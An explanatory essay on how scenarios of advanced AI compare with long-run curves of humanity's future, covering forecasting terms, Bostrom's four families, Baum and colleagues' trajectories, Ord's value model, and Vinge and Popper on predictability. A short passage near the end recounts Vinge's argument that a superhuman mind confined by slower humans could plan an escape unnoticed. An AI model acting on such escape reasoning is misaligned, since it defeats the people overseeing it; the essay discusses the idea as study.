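# Comparing scenarios of advanced AI with the long-run future of humanity

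## What scenarios are and what it takes to compare them

A scenario is a coherent description of one way the future could go. Military planners, oil companies, climate scientists and governments write scenarios, usually several at a time, and people who study artificial intelligence now write many. Philosophers have done something that looks similar on a far larger scale by drawing a handful of curves for the whole future of humanity. One curve falls to extinction, another levels off and another climbs without end.

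Suppose one graph covers humanity's whole future, perhaps a million years of it, and another covers AI up to 2030. The second may not be a close-up of part of the first, even though both show a line rising or falling over time. Their vertical axes may measure different things. One author may have calculated the line from data while the other drew it freehand, and one may be trying to predict the future while the other is asking which futures would be worth having.

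### Forecasts, projections, scenarios and stylised graphs

An example using time horizons shows the differences most clearly. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, such as 50%, where length is the time a skilled person would need. Suppose the best system at the end of 2026 has a time horizon of eight hours, a figure chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.

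A forecast is a statement of what will happen, with a stated or implied probability, that can be checked against events. An example is "There is a 60% chance that some system will have a time horizon of 2,000 hours, about a working year, by the end of 2030." No single event can refute a 60% forecast, so forecasters score many forecasts together, commonly with the Brier score. This is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The 60% forecast scores 0.16 if the system arrives in time and 0.36 if it does not. Lower is better, and answering 50% to everything scores 0.25. Convergence Analysis, a research group that works on AI strategy, reports a score of 0.207 for one set of yes-or-no questions about AI on the forecasting website Metaculus, which is slightly better than answering 50% every time.

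A projection is what follows from a set of assumptions. If the time horizon doubles every six months, it doubles eight times in four years, from 8 hours to 8 × 2⁸ = 2,048 hours at the end of 2030. If it doubles once a year, it reaches 8 × 2⁴ = 128 hours, a little over three working weeks. Both calculations are correct, but neither is a prediction unless someone also claims that its doubling time is the likely one. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate science, makes the same distinction in its *Definition of Terms Used Within the DDC Pages*, where a projection becomes a forecast when someone brands it "most likely".

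A scenario describes a series of events, not only a number. For example, a company in 2028 might have an AI system with a time horizon of several months and use it to design its successor. The company keeps the system off the market, a foreign government steals a copy, and by 2030 the two countries are negotiating under threat. The IPCC asks that such a description be coherent, internally consistent and plausible, and states that it is not a forecast. The panel's Fourth Assessment Report, IPCC (2007), describes scenarios as alternative images of the future "without ascribed likelihoods".

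A detailed scenario can be improbable even when every step in it is likely. Suppose a scenario has ten steps, each with an 80% chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened. The chance of all ten happening is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. With twenty such steps, it is about 1%. OTexts' *Scenario forecasting*, part of an online forecasting textbook, notes that other judgmental methods aim at a likely outcome, whereas each scenario may have a low probability. A contradiction between a scenario's steps is therefore a more serious objection to it than its low probability.

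This is also why authors tend to write a scenario set, a group of scenarios designed to differ from one another. The IPCC's report on emissions scenarios says that scientists can predict the future states of some physical systems, but that information about many social systems is too incomplete for this. For AI, Convergence Analysis cites a set of three scenarios by the economist Anton Korinek: business as usual, artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do nearly all human intellectual work) in about twenty years, and AGI in about five.

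Finally, somebody might draw the time horizon by hand as a line that stays low for a while and then bends sharply upward, with "capability" written up the side and no units. This is a stylised graph, meaning that its lines show the shape of an idea and nobody has calculated them from data or a model. One way to recognise a stylised graph is that a second person couldn't redraw its line from the author's assumptions, as they could with the projection above. A sketch may be the quickest way to convey "slow, then very fast", but readers can be misled if they take a date or a height from it.

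Scenario writing came out of nuclear strategy. Herman Kahn joined the RAND Corporation, then the research arm of the US Air Force, in 1947, and WikiEducator's *A brief history* traces scenario planning to his work there for the American military in the 1950s. Nobody had fought the kind of war the planners expected, so theory had to take the place of experience, as Farsight's *The Eccentric World of Herman Kahn* explains. Kahn (1967), in *The Use of Scenarios*, describes a scenario as a hypothetical sequence of events that could plausibly lead to some situation. One use he lists is as an artificial "case history", which makes up a little for the shortage of real ones.

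Kahn also answered critics who thought that scenarios could be dangerously far from reality. He replied that a scenario is not a predictive device, and that the critics could hardly be certain about a reality nobody knew yet. If a particular scenario was foolish, they should criticise that scenario rather than the method. This is partly fair, but a scenario that makes no prediction can still mislead, because vivid detail and calendar dates can lead readers to believe it. Kahn partly conceded this. He praised scenarios for dramatising the possibilities they focus on, but admitted in a parenthesis that they may do little or nothing for the others.

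### Unknown probabilities and unknown outcomes

People would need scenarios less if they could assign good probabilities to the future of AI. The economist Frank Knight gave the classic account of why this is sometimes impossible. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), he reserves the word "risk" for cases where people know how outcomes are distributed over a group of instances, either by calculation, as with dice, or from records, as with fire insurance. He uses "uncertainty" for cases where nobody can form such a group because the situation is "in a high degree unique".

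Forecasters prefer to start from a base rate, meaning how often similar events have happened before, but Convergence Analysis points out that there is no obvious class of events similar to the arrival of AGI. It also describes a tournament on existential risks that the Forecasting Research Institute ran with subject experts and "superforecasters", people with strong records in forecasting contests. After months of debate, the experts still gave much higher estimates of the risk of extinction from AI than the superforecasters did, and the organisers could not explain why neither group had persuaded the other.

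However, Knight's distinction is less strict than its reputation suggests. He writes that a person facing a one-off decision still puts an opinion into the form of odds and "feels" toward them as toward any other probability. So a person can give a unique event a 60% probability. But they have no record that would oblige anyone else to accept that number, which matters much more to a government than to a gambler.

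Deep uncertainty is a situation in which people cannot agree on the probabilities, the model, or the list of possible outcomes. Definitions vary a little. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* defines it as disagreement about the model, the probabilities, or how to value the outcomes. A course lecture, *Deep uncertainty*, applies the term where even the range of possible outcomes may be unknown, and gives the long-term impact of AI on society and the economy as an example.

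Not knowing the probabilities is a much milder problem than not knowing the outcomes. Suppose a government uses Korinek's three scenarios to assess a retraining programme for office workers. The programme would lose $1 billion under business as usual. It would gain $6 billion if AGI takes twenty years, but only $2 billion if AGI takes five, because the new jobs soon disappear too. Even if the government's advisers cannot agree on probabilities, the expected gain is a weighted average of these three numbers, so it must lie between −$1 billion and $6 billion. The government can ask whether it could bear the loss. It can also look for a robust policy, one that does acceptably well across many scenarios though it may be best in none, and RAND has formal methods for finding one.

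Now suppose there is a fourth outcome that nobody has thought of, so the bounds no longer hold. The advisers could add a row marked "something else" and give it 10%, and the probabilities would again sum to one. They still could not calculate the average, because nobody knows what the programme would gain or lose in a future that nobody has described.

Stirling, a science policy researcher, calls this state ignorance in *Keep It Complex* (2010). One of his examples is the damage that halogenated hydrocarbons did to the ozone layer. The chemicals seemed inert and benign, and early formal assessments did not list this harm as a possible risk at all. Some dissenters had warned of it, which suggests that a list is often incomplete because its compilers did not consult widely enough. But that cannot be the only reason. Steele and Stefánsson note in *Beyond Uncertainty* (2021) that people have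 no control over which possibilities they are aware of, and that each new one takes them by surprise. People do apparently learn in which situations such surprises are common.

Listing the possible scenarios is harder over long periods than over short ones. Most of the chip factories, companies and governments that will matter over the next four years already exist, and much of the argument is about how likely each scenario is. Over a million years, the list itself is guesswork. An author can make it complete by using very broad categories, such as whether humanity dies out before a given date, but each category then covers an enormous variety of futures and conveys little about any of them.

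Leaving out probabilities also has a drawback. *Multiple plausible futures*, an online explainer, points out that people can use a set of futures even when they think one is more likely than the others, but that doing so discards what they know about its likelihood. An author who has good reason to give one scenario a 70% probability, but presents four scenarios with equal space and no probabilities, withholds that estimate from the reader.

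### Four conditions for a comparison

A useful comparison of two scenarios needs a quantity that both describe, a period that both cover, the assumptions behind each, and a purpose.

Two graphs can be compared directly only if they show the same quantity. In the faster projection above, the time horizon of AI grows 256-fold by the end of 2030. A curve of human population might be almost flat over the same years without contradicting that projection, because the time horizon could grow that much while population rose, stood still or fell to zero. Comparing the two requires a link between them, such as an estimate of how much AI's ability to do longer tasks raises income or the chance of a catastrophe. The scale matters too, even when both graphs show the same quantity. On an ordinary axis, eight doublings make a line that stays near zero and then rises steeply. On a logarithmic axis, where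 each equal step upward multiplies the quantity by the same factor, the same numbers make a straight line, so someone who compares the shapes will see an explosion in one graph and steady progress in the other.

The difference in time span is the biggest problem in comparing a five-year AI scenario with a million-year curve. If a million years are drawn across a page twenty centimetres wide, five years take up a thousandth of a millimetre, and a pen line half a millimetre thick covers 2,500 years. An AI boom would look the same at that scale whether it took five years or five centuries, so the curve gives no reason to prefer either. Extending the short curve doesn't help either. If the eight-hour time horizon kept doubling every six months, it would exceed the age of the universe after about 22 years, which shows only that the assumption has to fail before then.

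A conditional forecast can still connect the two spans. This is a forecast of what happens if a stated scenario comes true. For example, someone might argue that if the negotiations of 2030 break down, humanity's chance of surviving the following century drops by five percentage points. The short scenario would then bear on which of the long curves humanity follows. But that is a large claim and needs its own evidence, which lining up the graphs can't provide.

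Comparing scenarios requires knowing their assumptions. Take the two projections of 2,048 hours and 128 hours. If both authors state their doubling times, their disagreement comes down to one number, and a year or two of measurements will help settle it. If they don't, a reader can't tell whether they disagree about technology or whether one of them has assumed a shortage of chips or a new law. Stirling found a similar problem in energy policy. He compiled 63 studies of what different energy technologies cost in damage to health and the environment. Many of the studies gave tiny ranges of uncertainty or none, yet their results differed by many orders of magnitude, and together they could support almost any ranking of the technologies. He recommends that experts present several interpretations, each with its assumptions stated.

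AI scenarios depend on many assumptions. Convergence Analysis pairs Korinek's three scenarios with three levels of difficulty that the AI company Anthropic considers for making AI safe, which gives nine combinations. Most people who worry about AI would rather have AGI in twenty years than in five, but sooner might be better if safety turns out to be easy. So if two authors both assume AGI in five years, one can describe a splendid future and the other a terrible one. A study by Kilian and colleagues, which Convergence Analysis reviews, uses 14 factors with 47 possible settings between them. These combine into 15,116,544 scenarios. Any two published scenarios are likely to differ in several settings at once, and unless both authors list theirs, nobody can trace the difference in outcome to any one of them.

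Purpose is the condition that readers most easily overlook. The IPCC distinguished four main purposes even for emissions scenarios, a fairly narrow kind. For scenarios of AI and of humanity's future, three are enough: prediction, preparation and valuation. As a prediction, the story of the stolen AI system fails if no theft has happened by 2030. A security agency might instead use the story for preparation, to find out whether its staff would notice such a theft, much as the oil company Shell has used scenarios to prepare its managers for shocks. If the exercise reveals a weakness in the agency's defences, the scenario has been useful whether or not a theft ever happens.

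Scenarios can also be used for valuation. A philosopher may draw a million-year curve to ask how much would be lost if humanity died out early. Suppose, crudely, that each year of human civilisation counts as one unit of value. Extinction at the end of 2030 would then lose about a million units. That figure depends on the moral judgement that distant years count as much as near ones, and people who reject this judgement will get a different figure from the same curve. The figure also leaves out how likely extinction is, so it has to be multiplied by a probability to give an expected loss. At one in a thousand, the expected loss is a thousand units. An AI scenario written for preparation can't supply that probability, however frightening and detailed it is, because it was never assigned one.

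## Curves of humanity's whole future: Bostrom's four families and Ord's measure of value

In *The Future of Humanity*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) sorts possible long-run futures into four families: extinction, recurrent collapse, plateau and posthumanity. He graphs "technological development" against time, with 2007 marked on the time axis. Two boundaries divide each graph into pre-human, human and posthuman conditions. The extinction line drops sharply within a few decades of 2007. The recurrent collapse line rises and falls within the human band forever, and the plateau line levels off there. Posthumanity covers any line that crosses the upper boundary, whether gradually or almost vertically.

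These graphs are stylised and have no units on the vertical axis. Bostrom warns that "up" is not necessarily "better". A tyranny with excellent surveillance could rank higher on this axis than a free society without it.

People can barely predict the next five years, which is an obvious objection to drawing curves that span a hundred thousand. Bostrom replies that the distant future need not be harder to predict than the near future. It may be hard to know where a traveller will be an hour into her journey but easy to know that she will have arrived after five hours. This argument works well for events determined by physics, such as the death of the Sun, but less well for choosing among the four families, because nobody knows which outcome humanity is heading towards.

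### What counts as each family

Humanity could cease to exist by turning into something else or by dying out with no meaningful successor. Only dying out belongs to the extinction family, and Bostrom picks a horizon of a hundred thousand years to make the idea definite.

Recurrent collapse means that civilisation repeatedly falls and rebuilds, without humanity ever going extinct or reaching a posthuman condition. Bostrom thinks this would take a very finely balanced cause, one that brings down every advanced civilisation, including those that know what happened to their predecessors, but never wipes out the species.

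A plateau can mean stasis near today's level or further growth that stops short of the posthuman boundary. Stasis would break with long trends. If the world economy kept the pace of the half-century before Bostrom wrote, it would be seven times larger by 2050 and almost fifty times larger by 2100. For a later plateau, Bostrom considers three explanations and rejects each. Physical law seems to permit posthuman technologies. Technical difficulty would have to block every route to them, including biotechnology, nanotechnology and AI, rather than just slow progress. A deliberate halt would require every country to stop and keep to that decision for tens of thousands of years.

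Posthumanity requires at least one of the following:

- a population above one trillion
- a life expectancy above 500 years
- a large share of people with cognitive abilities more than two standard deviations above the current human maximum
- near-complete control over sensory input, for most people most of the time
- psychological suffering becoming rare
- any other change of comparable size

A world needs only one item on the list to count as posthuman. Bostrom estimates that people who kept the death rate of a twenty-year-old would live about a thousand years on average, so a cure for ageing could make the world posthuman without any change in intelligence or population. He admits that the definition is vague and arbitrary. His argument also depends partly on it, because a plateau can last only if no item on the list ever comes about. If he had required all of the changes together, many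 futures that he counts as posthuman would be plateaus.

### How the probabilities change with time

According to Bostrom, the cumulative probabilities of extinction and of posthumanity can only rise with time, while a lasting plateau or an endless cycle of collapse becomes less likely the further ahead one looks.

The rising half of this claim is true by definition. The probability that something has happened by a given date cannot fall as the date moves later. This is true of any event, including a first thousand-year plateau, and it gives no information about how high the probability will go. The other half is more informative, because a civilisation that stays in the human band has to avoid both ways out of it, century after century.

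If each century spent in the human band carries a 1% chance of extinction and a 2% chance of becoming posthuman, the chance of still being in the band after a hundred centuries is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. Since extinction is half as likely as posthumanity in each of those centuries, the chance that extinction came first rises towards one third, and the chance that posthumanity came first rises towards two thirds. A posthuman civilisation might still die out later or, as Bostrom accepts, fall back into the human condition. The chance of being posthuman at a given time can therefore fall even as the chance of ever having become posthuman rises.

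Extinction is different because it is permanent. If the risk stays at 1% per century, humanity's chance of surviving a hundred centuries is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. After a thousand centuries, which is Bostrom's horizon, it is about one in 23,000. The chance of survival is about 37% whenever the number of periods equals one divided by the risk per period, so a risk of only 0.01% per century leaves the same chance after a million years. A commenter on the forum post *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* objects to calling a risk of that size small.

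Any constant risk, however small, brings the chance of survival towards zero over time. *Survival Strategies* (2008) describes a case that avoids this, in which the chance of surviving each period keeps improving. Suppose the chance is p in the first period, p raised to the power b in the second, p to the power b² in the third, and so on, with b between zero and one. Multiplying these gives the chance of surviving for ever, which is p raised to the power 1/(1 − b). If p and b are both 0.99 and each period is a century, the exponent is 100, so surviving for ever is as likely as surviving 100 centuries at a constant risk of 1% per century.

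A falling risk is not enough by itself, though. It has to fall fast enough, as a comparison of three cases shows.

| Extinction risk per century | Alive after 100 centuries | Alive after 1,000 centuries | Alive for ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1% | 37% | 0.004% | 0% |
| 1/100, then 1/101, then 1/102, and so on | 50% | 9% | 0% |
| 1%, shrinking by about a hundredth of itself each century | 53% | 37% | 37% |

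In the bottom row, the probability of extinction rises every century but never passes 63%. For extinction to remain uncertain, the risks of all future centuries must add up to a finite number, which they don't in the middle row. Bostrom states the same condition for recurrent collapse, which is certain to end unless the chance of a breakout shrinks quickly enough. The condition also applies to plateaus, which he gives slightly better prospects than cycles of collapse because a very stable political system with strong powers of surveillance might preserve itself.

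Whether the risk of extinction will fall is a factual question. Bostrom lists several reasons why it might. If a civilisation survives the creation of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, the AI could guide it. Settlements around other stars would be hard to destroy all at once. If the dangerous inventions all arrive within a few centuries, anyone who survives that period will face no new ones. The forum commenter adds that richer people will probably spend more on safety.

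The risk could also rise. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) includes a model in which transformative AI runs the world without reducing existential risks and the extinction rate is proportional to the logarithm of consumption. If consumption grows exponentially, that rate rises by the same amount each century. Suppose, for illustration, that the risk is 1% in the first century, 2% in the second and so on up to 20% in the twentieth. The chance of surviving all twenty centuries would be about 10%, compared with 82% if the risk stayed at 1%.

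Estimates of the current extinction risk also vary widely. Bostrom quotes the philosopher John Leslie, who put the chance of extinction within five centuries at 30%. Spread evenly, that risk is nearly 7% per century, and at that rate humanity would have about a 1 in 1,250 chance of lasting ten thousand years. Bostrom suspects that people who think the danger is severe are more likely to write books about it. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to sceptics of the subject, discusses the economist Nicholas Stern's figure of 0.1% per year, which another economist, Yew-Kwang Ng, considers at least ten times too high.

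At Stern's annual risk of 0.1%, the chance of surviving ten thousand years is about one in 22,000, and at Ng's 0.01% it is 37%. Someone who finds the two equally credible should average these survival chances, which gives 18%. Averaging the annual risks first would give a survival chance of 0.4%, which is far too pessimistic. Over long periods, nearly all the surviving futures are ones in which the risk was low all along, so uncertainty about a constant risk has much the same effect as a risk that falls over time.

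### Baum and colleagues' four classes

*Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization* (Baum, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019) divides humanity's possible futures differently, into status quo trajectories, in which civilisation stays broadly as it is; catastrophe trajectories; technological transformation trajectories; and astronomical trajectories, in which civilisation spreads beyond Earth.

The four classes match Bostrom's families only loosely. Status quo trajectories resemble his plateau but allow current trends to continue, so they would include any of the United Nations' population projections for 2100, which run from roughly 9.5 to 13.5 billion people. The catastrophe class includes both extinction and disasters that people survive, whether or not they recover. Space settlement, which Bostrom would mostly put under posthumanity, has its own class. The classes also overlap, since a new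 technology could cause a catastrophe or make space settlement possible. Anyone assigning the four classes probabilities that sum to one would therefore first have to decide which class each overlapping future belongs in.

Baum and colleagues deliberately leave the vertical axis of their graphs unlabelled. It stands for some total measure of civilisation, left open so that readers with different ethical views can use different measures. The choice of measure can reverse the direction of a curve. If a new technology allowed a few people to enslave a growing population, a graph of population would rise sharply, while a graph of total welfare, which unlike population can be negative, would fall steeply below zero.

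They agree with Bostrom that the status quo probably can't last. The Sun will make Earth uninhabitable in a few hundred million to a few billion years, and mass extinctions have been frequent enough that today's civilisation would be unlikely to last that long. They add that people living in a civilisation may overestimate how durable it is.

The disagreement about recovery is sharper. Bostrom finds it hard to think of a plausible collapse that people survive but can never rebuild from, whereas Baum and colleagues think losing industry could be one. They expect survivors who lose agriculture to redevelop it in most cases, helped by better crops and by books. But industry began only once, in Britain, perhaps because of an unusual combination of cheap energy, expensive labour and scientific culture, and the most accessible fossil fuels are now gone. Survivors could still take refined metal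 from ruined cities and power from rivers. Baum and colleagues tentatively give recovery and permanent loss comparable probabilities once industry has disappeared.

If they are right, a catastrophe could lead to a very long pre-industrial plateau, though Bostrom's argument suggests this is unlikely. People on that plateau would remain in danger because they could not deflect an asteroid without industry, and a constant risk of extinction would accumulate for as long as the plateau lasted. Both their view and Bostrom's rest on thin evidence, since there has been only one industrial revolution and no global collapse.

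The paper also compares a civilisation that doubles in every period with a copy that starts one period late, and so is half the size while both are growing. Whether the delay matters in the long run depends on what ends the growth. If growth stops at a fixed size, for example because the habitable planets run out, the late starter catches up. If growth stops on a fixed date, the late starter stays half as large for good.

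### Ord's area under the curve

In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, the philosopher Toby Ord makes this dependence precise. The chapter appears in *Essays on Longtermism* (2025, edited by Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad), a volume on the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. Ord's vertical axis shows v(t), the value that humanity produces per year at time t. The total value of the future is the area under v(t) from now until the end time τ, or equivalently the average value per year multiplied by the number of years.

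v(t) measures different things under different moral theories. For a classical utilitarian it is happiness minus suffering at time t, but under other theories it could also include knowledge, art or equality. Ord requires that value can be added up and that each part of it belongs to a particular time. This rules out, for example, judging the future by the average wellbeing of everyone who will ever live. He does not discount later years, and he avoids infinite totals by considering only futures that end.

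He then describes four idealised ways of changing the curve. An advancement shifts it to the left, so humanity reaches every later stage sooner by a fixed amount of time. A speed-up compresses it horizontally, so the time saved keeps growing. A gain raises the curve by a constant amount, and an enhancement multiplies it by a constant factor.

Advancements show most clearly why the end date matters. Suppose value at time t is v(t) = t, and the end date is 100 units of time. Value rises steadily from zero to 100, so the triangle under the curve has an area of 100 × 100 / 2 = 5,000. If all progress comes one unit earlier, value at each moment is t + 1.

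If the end date stays at 100, perhaps because an asteroid will hit Earth then, the new area is 5,100. Humanity skips its first unit of time, worth 0.5, and gains one at the end, worth 100.5, so the advancement is worth +100.

If the end date also moves earlier, to 99, humanity skips the same first unit and gains nothing later to make up for it. The area is 4,999.5, so the advancement's value is now negative, at −0.5, even though people at every date before the end are better off than they would have been.

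Ord gives approximations that avoid calculating whole areas. If the end is fixed, the advancement is worth the length of the advance times the difference between the final and present values, which here is 1 × (100 − 0) = 100. If the end moves, the advancement loses the present value times the length of the advance. Here that gives zero, which misses the small loss. The approximation treats the skipped period as a rectangle whose height is the present value, so it fails when the present value is zero.

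The loss is small only because value starts at zero in this example. If value instead rises from 50 to 150, advancing by one unit still gains 100 with a fixed end, but loses 50.5 if the end also comes one unit earlier. The advancement breaks even if the end comes 0.995 units earlier in the original example, and about 0.66 units earlier in the second. If progress makes the end come two units earlier, the advancement loses 100 in the original example, as much as it gained with a fixed end.

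Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024) gives examples of both kinds of ending. The death of the Sun, an asteroid or a supervolcano would come at the same time however fast humanity progressed. Nuclear war or the early exhaustion of resources would come sooner if progress were faster. Ord takes no position on which kind is more likely. He criticizes economists who praise faster progress for usually assuming an endless future, in which the problem never comes up. He adds that even when an advancement brings later dangers forward, it might still be good if it skips the dangers of the period it jumps over.

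The length of the future matters for some of the changes and hardly at all for others. In the table below, the short future is the triangle above. The long future has the same rise to 100, then stays there until time 10,000, for a total of 995,000.

| Change | Effect in the short future | Effect in the long future |
|---|---|---|
| Advancement by 1 unit, end fixed | +100 | +99.5 |
| Advancement by 1 unit, end moves forward by 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
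| Speed-up of 1%, end fixed | +50 | +49.5 |
| Speed-up of 1%, end moves forward in proportion | −49.5 | −9,851 |
| Gain of 1 at every moment | +100 | +10,000 |
| Enhancement of 1% | +50 | +9,950 |

An advancement is worth about the same however long the plateau lasts, while the value of gains and enhancements grows with its length. Reducing a near-term risk of extinction behaves like an enhancement, since it multiplies the expected value of everything that follows. Raising the chance of survival from 80% to 81% would add 9,950 to the expected value of the long future. Ord concludes that pure advancements will rarely compete. In a future of a million years, bringing all progress forward by a year is worth roughly as much as a one-in-a-million improvement in the chance of survival, and he thinks the latter is much easier to achieve.

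This comparison assumes that the long future arrives once the present danger has passed. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of a paper by David Thorstad, one of the volume's editors, describes a model that discounts each century by the chance that humanity has already died out. If each century is worth one unit and the risk stays at 1% per century, surviving the present century brings an expected total of 100 centuries, counting this one, and one percentage point of extra safety now is worth one century. If the risk stays at 20%, the expected total is five centuries, and the same percentage point is worth a twentieth of a century. Thorstad concludes that the case for reducing existential risk is stronger when the risk is lower. People who consider the present very dangerous can avoid this conclusion only by arguing that the danger will soon fall, so they need something like the bottom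 row of the earlier table.

In the online discussion of *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, William MacAskill, another philosopher of the long-run future, argued for separating the length of the future from its average value. More years are good only if those years are good, whereas a higher average is always an improvement. Ord had also suggested that people might make most lasting improvements eventually anyway. MacAskill answered that they might not want to, since a society with mistaken values may see no reason to change them. He thinks this is also why AI systems with worthless goals would be so bad over the long run. Ord replied that a world locked permanently into a wrong moral system might count as an existential catastrophe in his terms, so their disagreement is partly about how to define the term.

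### Where an AI scenario to 2030 fits

A detailed scenario might have AI advance very quickly until 2030 and end with most people still alive and governments arguing about what to do next. On Bostrom's graph this is a short, steep rise. After 2030 the line could continue into posthumanity, flatten out under a treaty that everybody keeps, fall and recover repeatedly, or stop with extinction in 2060. The scenario therefore describes only the start of a curve that could belong to any of his four families.

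Such an opening can still be evidence about which curve humanity is on, but only if it is more common on some curves than on others. Suppose someone starts with probabilities of 20% for extinction, 20% for a lasting plateau and 60% for posthumanity, leaving out recurrent collapse for simplicity. They think an AI boom by 2030 has a 50% chance of happening if humanity is on the way to either extinction or posthumanity, and a 25% chance if it is on the way to a plateau. If the boom happens, the probabilities become 22%, 11% and 67%. The plateau has lost nearly half its probability, but posthumanity is still three times as likely as extinction. To change that ratio, the scenario would need a feature that is more common on one of those two paths, such as reliable methods for controlling AI systems, and an argument for why it is more common there.

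A scenario in which everybody dies by 2030 is an exception, because the curve ends there and a four-year story determines all of it.

Lasting lock-in is the other exception, though it is harder to establish. A scenario might end in 2030 with one government, company or AI system in control of the world, but that control might not last. If the regime had a 1% chance per century of losing control, it would have only a 37% chance of lasting ten thousand years. Lock-in for a million years would require a chance of failure that is far smaller or falls quickly. AI might make this possible by keeping rulers' instructions unchanged across generations, but that needs a separate argument, because events before 2030 cannot establish it.

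The same ending can belong to different curves under the three frameworks. Suppose AI systems replace humans and build a flourishing civilisation. Baum and colleagues count as human any civilisation that traces back to the current population, including one led by machines that people designed, so their curve continues. For Bostrom, it would depend on whether the machines are a meaningful continuation of humanity. In the discussion of his chapter, Ord says he includes "worthy successors", meaning beings that can steer the future and also matter morally in themselves. Readers can't place an AI scenario on Bostrom's or Ord's curves if it doesn't describe what the machines are like.

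In Ord's framework, building AI systems a year before a rival would have is an advancement, not a speed-up, and its value depends on whether it also brings forward humanity's end. Ord agrees that advancing AI could advance nearly everything else, but he thinks it would be easier to reduce existential risk by one part in a million than to bring AI forward by a year without adding enough risk to outweigh the benefit. Even if a scenario correctly describes the cures and wealth of 2030, the boom that produced them might have made the future as a whole worse if it brought forward a catastrophe in 2090.

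## Vinge's limit on prediction and Popper's argument from future knowledge

Bostrom and Ord assume people can say something useful about the distant future. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge and the philosopher Karl Popper each gave a reason to doubt this. Vinge thought people cannot foresee what happens once minds greater than their own exist. Popper thought people cannot predict history insofar as it depends on discoveries nobody has made yet.

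### Vinge's date and Vinge's wall

Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, predicted that people would create intelligence greater than their own within thirty years. He listed four routes: computers that become intelligent, networks that become intelligent together with their users, close links between people and machines, and biological improvement of the brain. The first three depended largely on better computer hardware, and he based his date mainly on its steady improvement over previous decades. A colleague had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been promising such things for thirty years, so Vinge gave calendar years, writing that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

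The lower limit has held, and in December 2026 the upper one is four years away. Even then people may disagree about whether Vinge was right, because he gives no test for "greater than human intelligence". A system that outdoes every mathematician but can't run a small shop would qualify on some readings and not on others. Vinge does name a sign that would count against him, which is hardware progress levelling off in the early 2000s. He expected this if single neurons do far more computing than most people believed, in which case the hardware of 1992 might have been ten billion times too weak to match a brain. Progress would level off because engineers could not automate the design of ever more complex chips. Computing power kept growing, so this sign did not appear.

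Vinge also claims, without giving a date, that the arrival of superhuman intelligence will be a singularity, a point where "our models must be discarded". He reports that science fiction writers had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future". He bases the claim on an analogy with natural selection. Humans solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does because they can try things out in their heads, and he expects superhuman minds to outpace humans in the same way.

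Either claim could be true without the other. If superhuman AI arrives in 2060, Vinge had the wrong date, but the years after 2060 might be just as hard to predict as he thought. Its arrival in 2029 would confirm his date without being evidence that people in 2028 could not foresee the events of 2035.

Vinge himself makes predictions beyond this limit. He argues, for example, that people could not safely confine a superhuman mind. He asks readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. The prisoner would have ten years to plan an escape while about five minutes passed for the masters. Vinge also expects superhuman minds to copy and merge parts of themselves, and he considers human extinction possible. By 2005, in his *Talk for USENIX'05*, he was presenting the singularity as one scenario among several and calling it "a little extreme". The limit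 is much more believable as a claim about the details of the future than as a claim that nobody can know anything about it.

### Popper's five steps

Popper's target was historicism, his name for the view that scientific laws allow people to predict the course of history. Marxism was his main example. *Can we predict the future course of history?*, a blog post on his book *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), sets out the argument:

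1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. Therefore no scientific theory of historical development can serve as a basis for predicting history.
5. Therefore the basic aim of historicism is mistaken.

The argument depends almost entirely on step 2, since few people would deny step 1 and the other steps are conclusions. Popper's short defence of step 2 is that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". For example, if someone in 1957 had fully understood how the internet would work, that understanding would have been part of the knowledge of 1957.

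Popper admitted that this was not a proof. In 1982 he published a longer argument that no scientific predictor, whether a person or a machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods. As a simple illustration, if a computer's fastest method for a calculation takes a full day, it can't print the answer sooner. A faster computer could, but humanity has no faster civilisation that could predict its future knowledge.

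Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that the short defence is true only by definition. If "future knowledge" means knowledge that nobody has yet, then nobody has it yet, but it doesn't follow that there will be any. In the same way, a professor can't show that students will fail some exam questions by saying that they can't know the answers they don't know. The objection succeeds against Popper's claim to have "strictly logical reasons". It weakens his conclusion much less, because past discoveries have repeatedly surprised people, and the article accepts that this will probably continue. Step 2 is then a generalisation from experience, like most of what people believe about the future.

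*Predictability and the growth of knowledge* (Lagerspetz, 2004) defends Popper's argument against some of its critics but concludes that the argument itself rests on a weak form of historicism, which makes Popper's position slightly awkward. One possible reason for this charge is that Popper has to assume that knowledge will keep shaping history before he can conclude anything about the future, and this assumption is already a general claim about how history goes.

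People can also foresee a discovery without being able to make it. Around 1900, as Mises Wire notes, some people predicted television with no idea how to build it. Vinge's date is the same kind of prediction, since he expects people to learn how to create superhuman minds but can't explain how they will do it. If step 2 ruled out even such outline predictions, it would also rule out Vinge's date. One can't simply combine the two arguments, because Vinge needs the growth of knowledge to be roughly predictable until the singularity and unpredictable afterwards, whereas Popper thinks it is unpredictable all along.

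Popper's argument applies to historical developments only to the extent that new knowledge may affect them, a limit he stated himself but which people who cite the argument often leave out. *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives*, an essay that defends Popper, reports the objection that astronomers and climate scientists do make long-run predictions. Popper's limit leaves room for such predictions. For example, the Sun will grow brighter whatever people discover, though whether anybody will still be living on Earth by then depends very much on future knowledge.

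### Predicting the winner but not the moves

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky is the best-known source of a chess-based reply to Vinge. In 1997 the computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. The online article *Vingean uncertainty* explains that anyone who could predict each of Deep Blue's moves could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. Its programmers could not predict each move, but they knew that it would try to win and would probably succeed.

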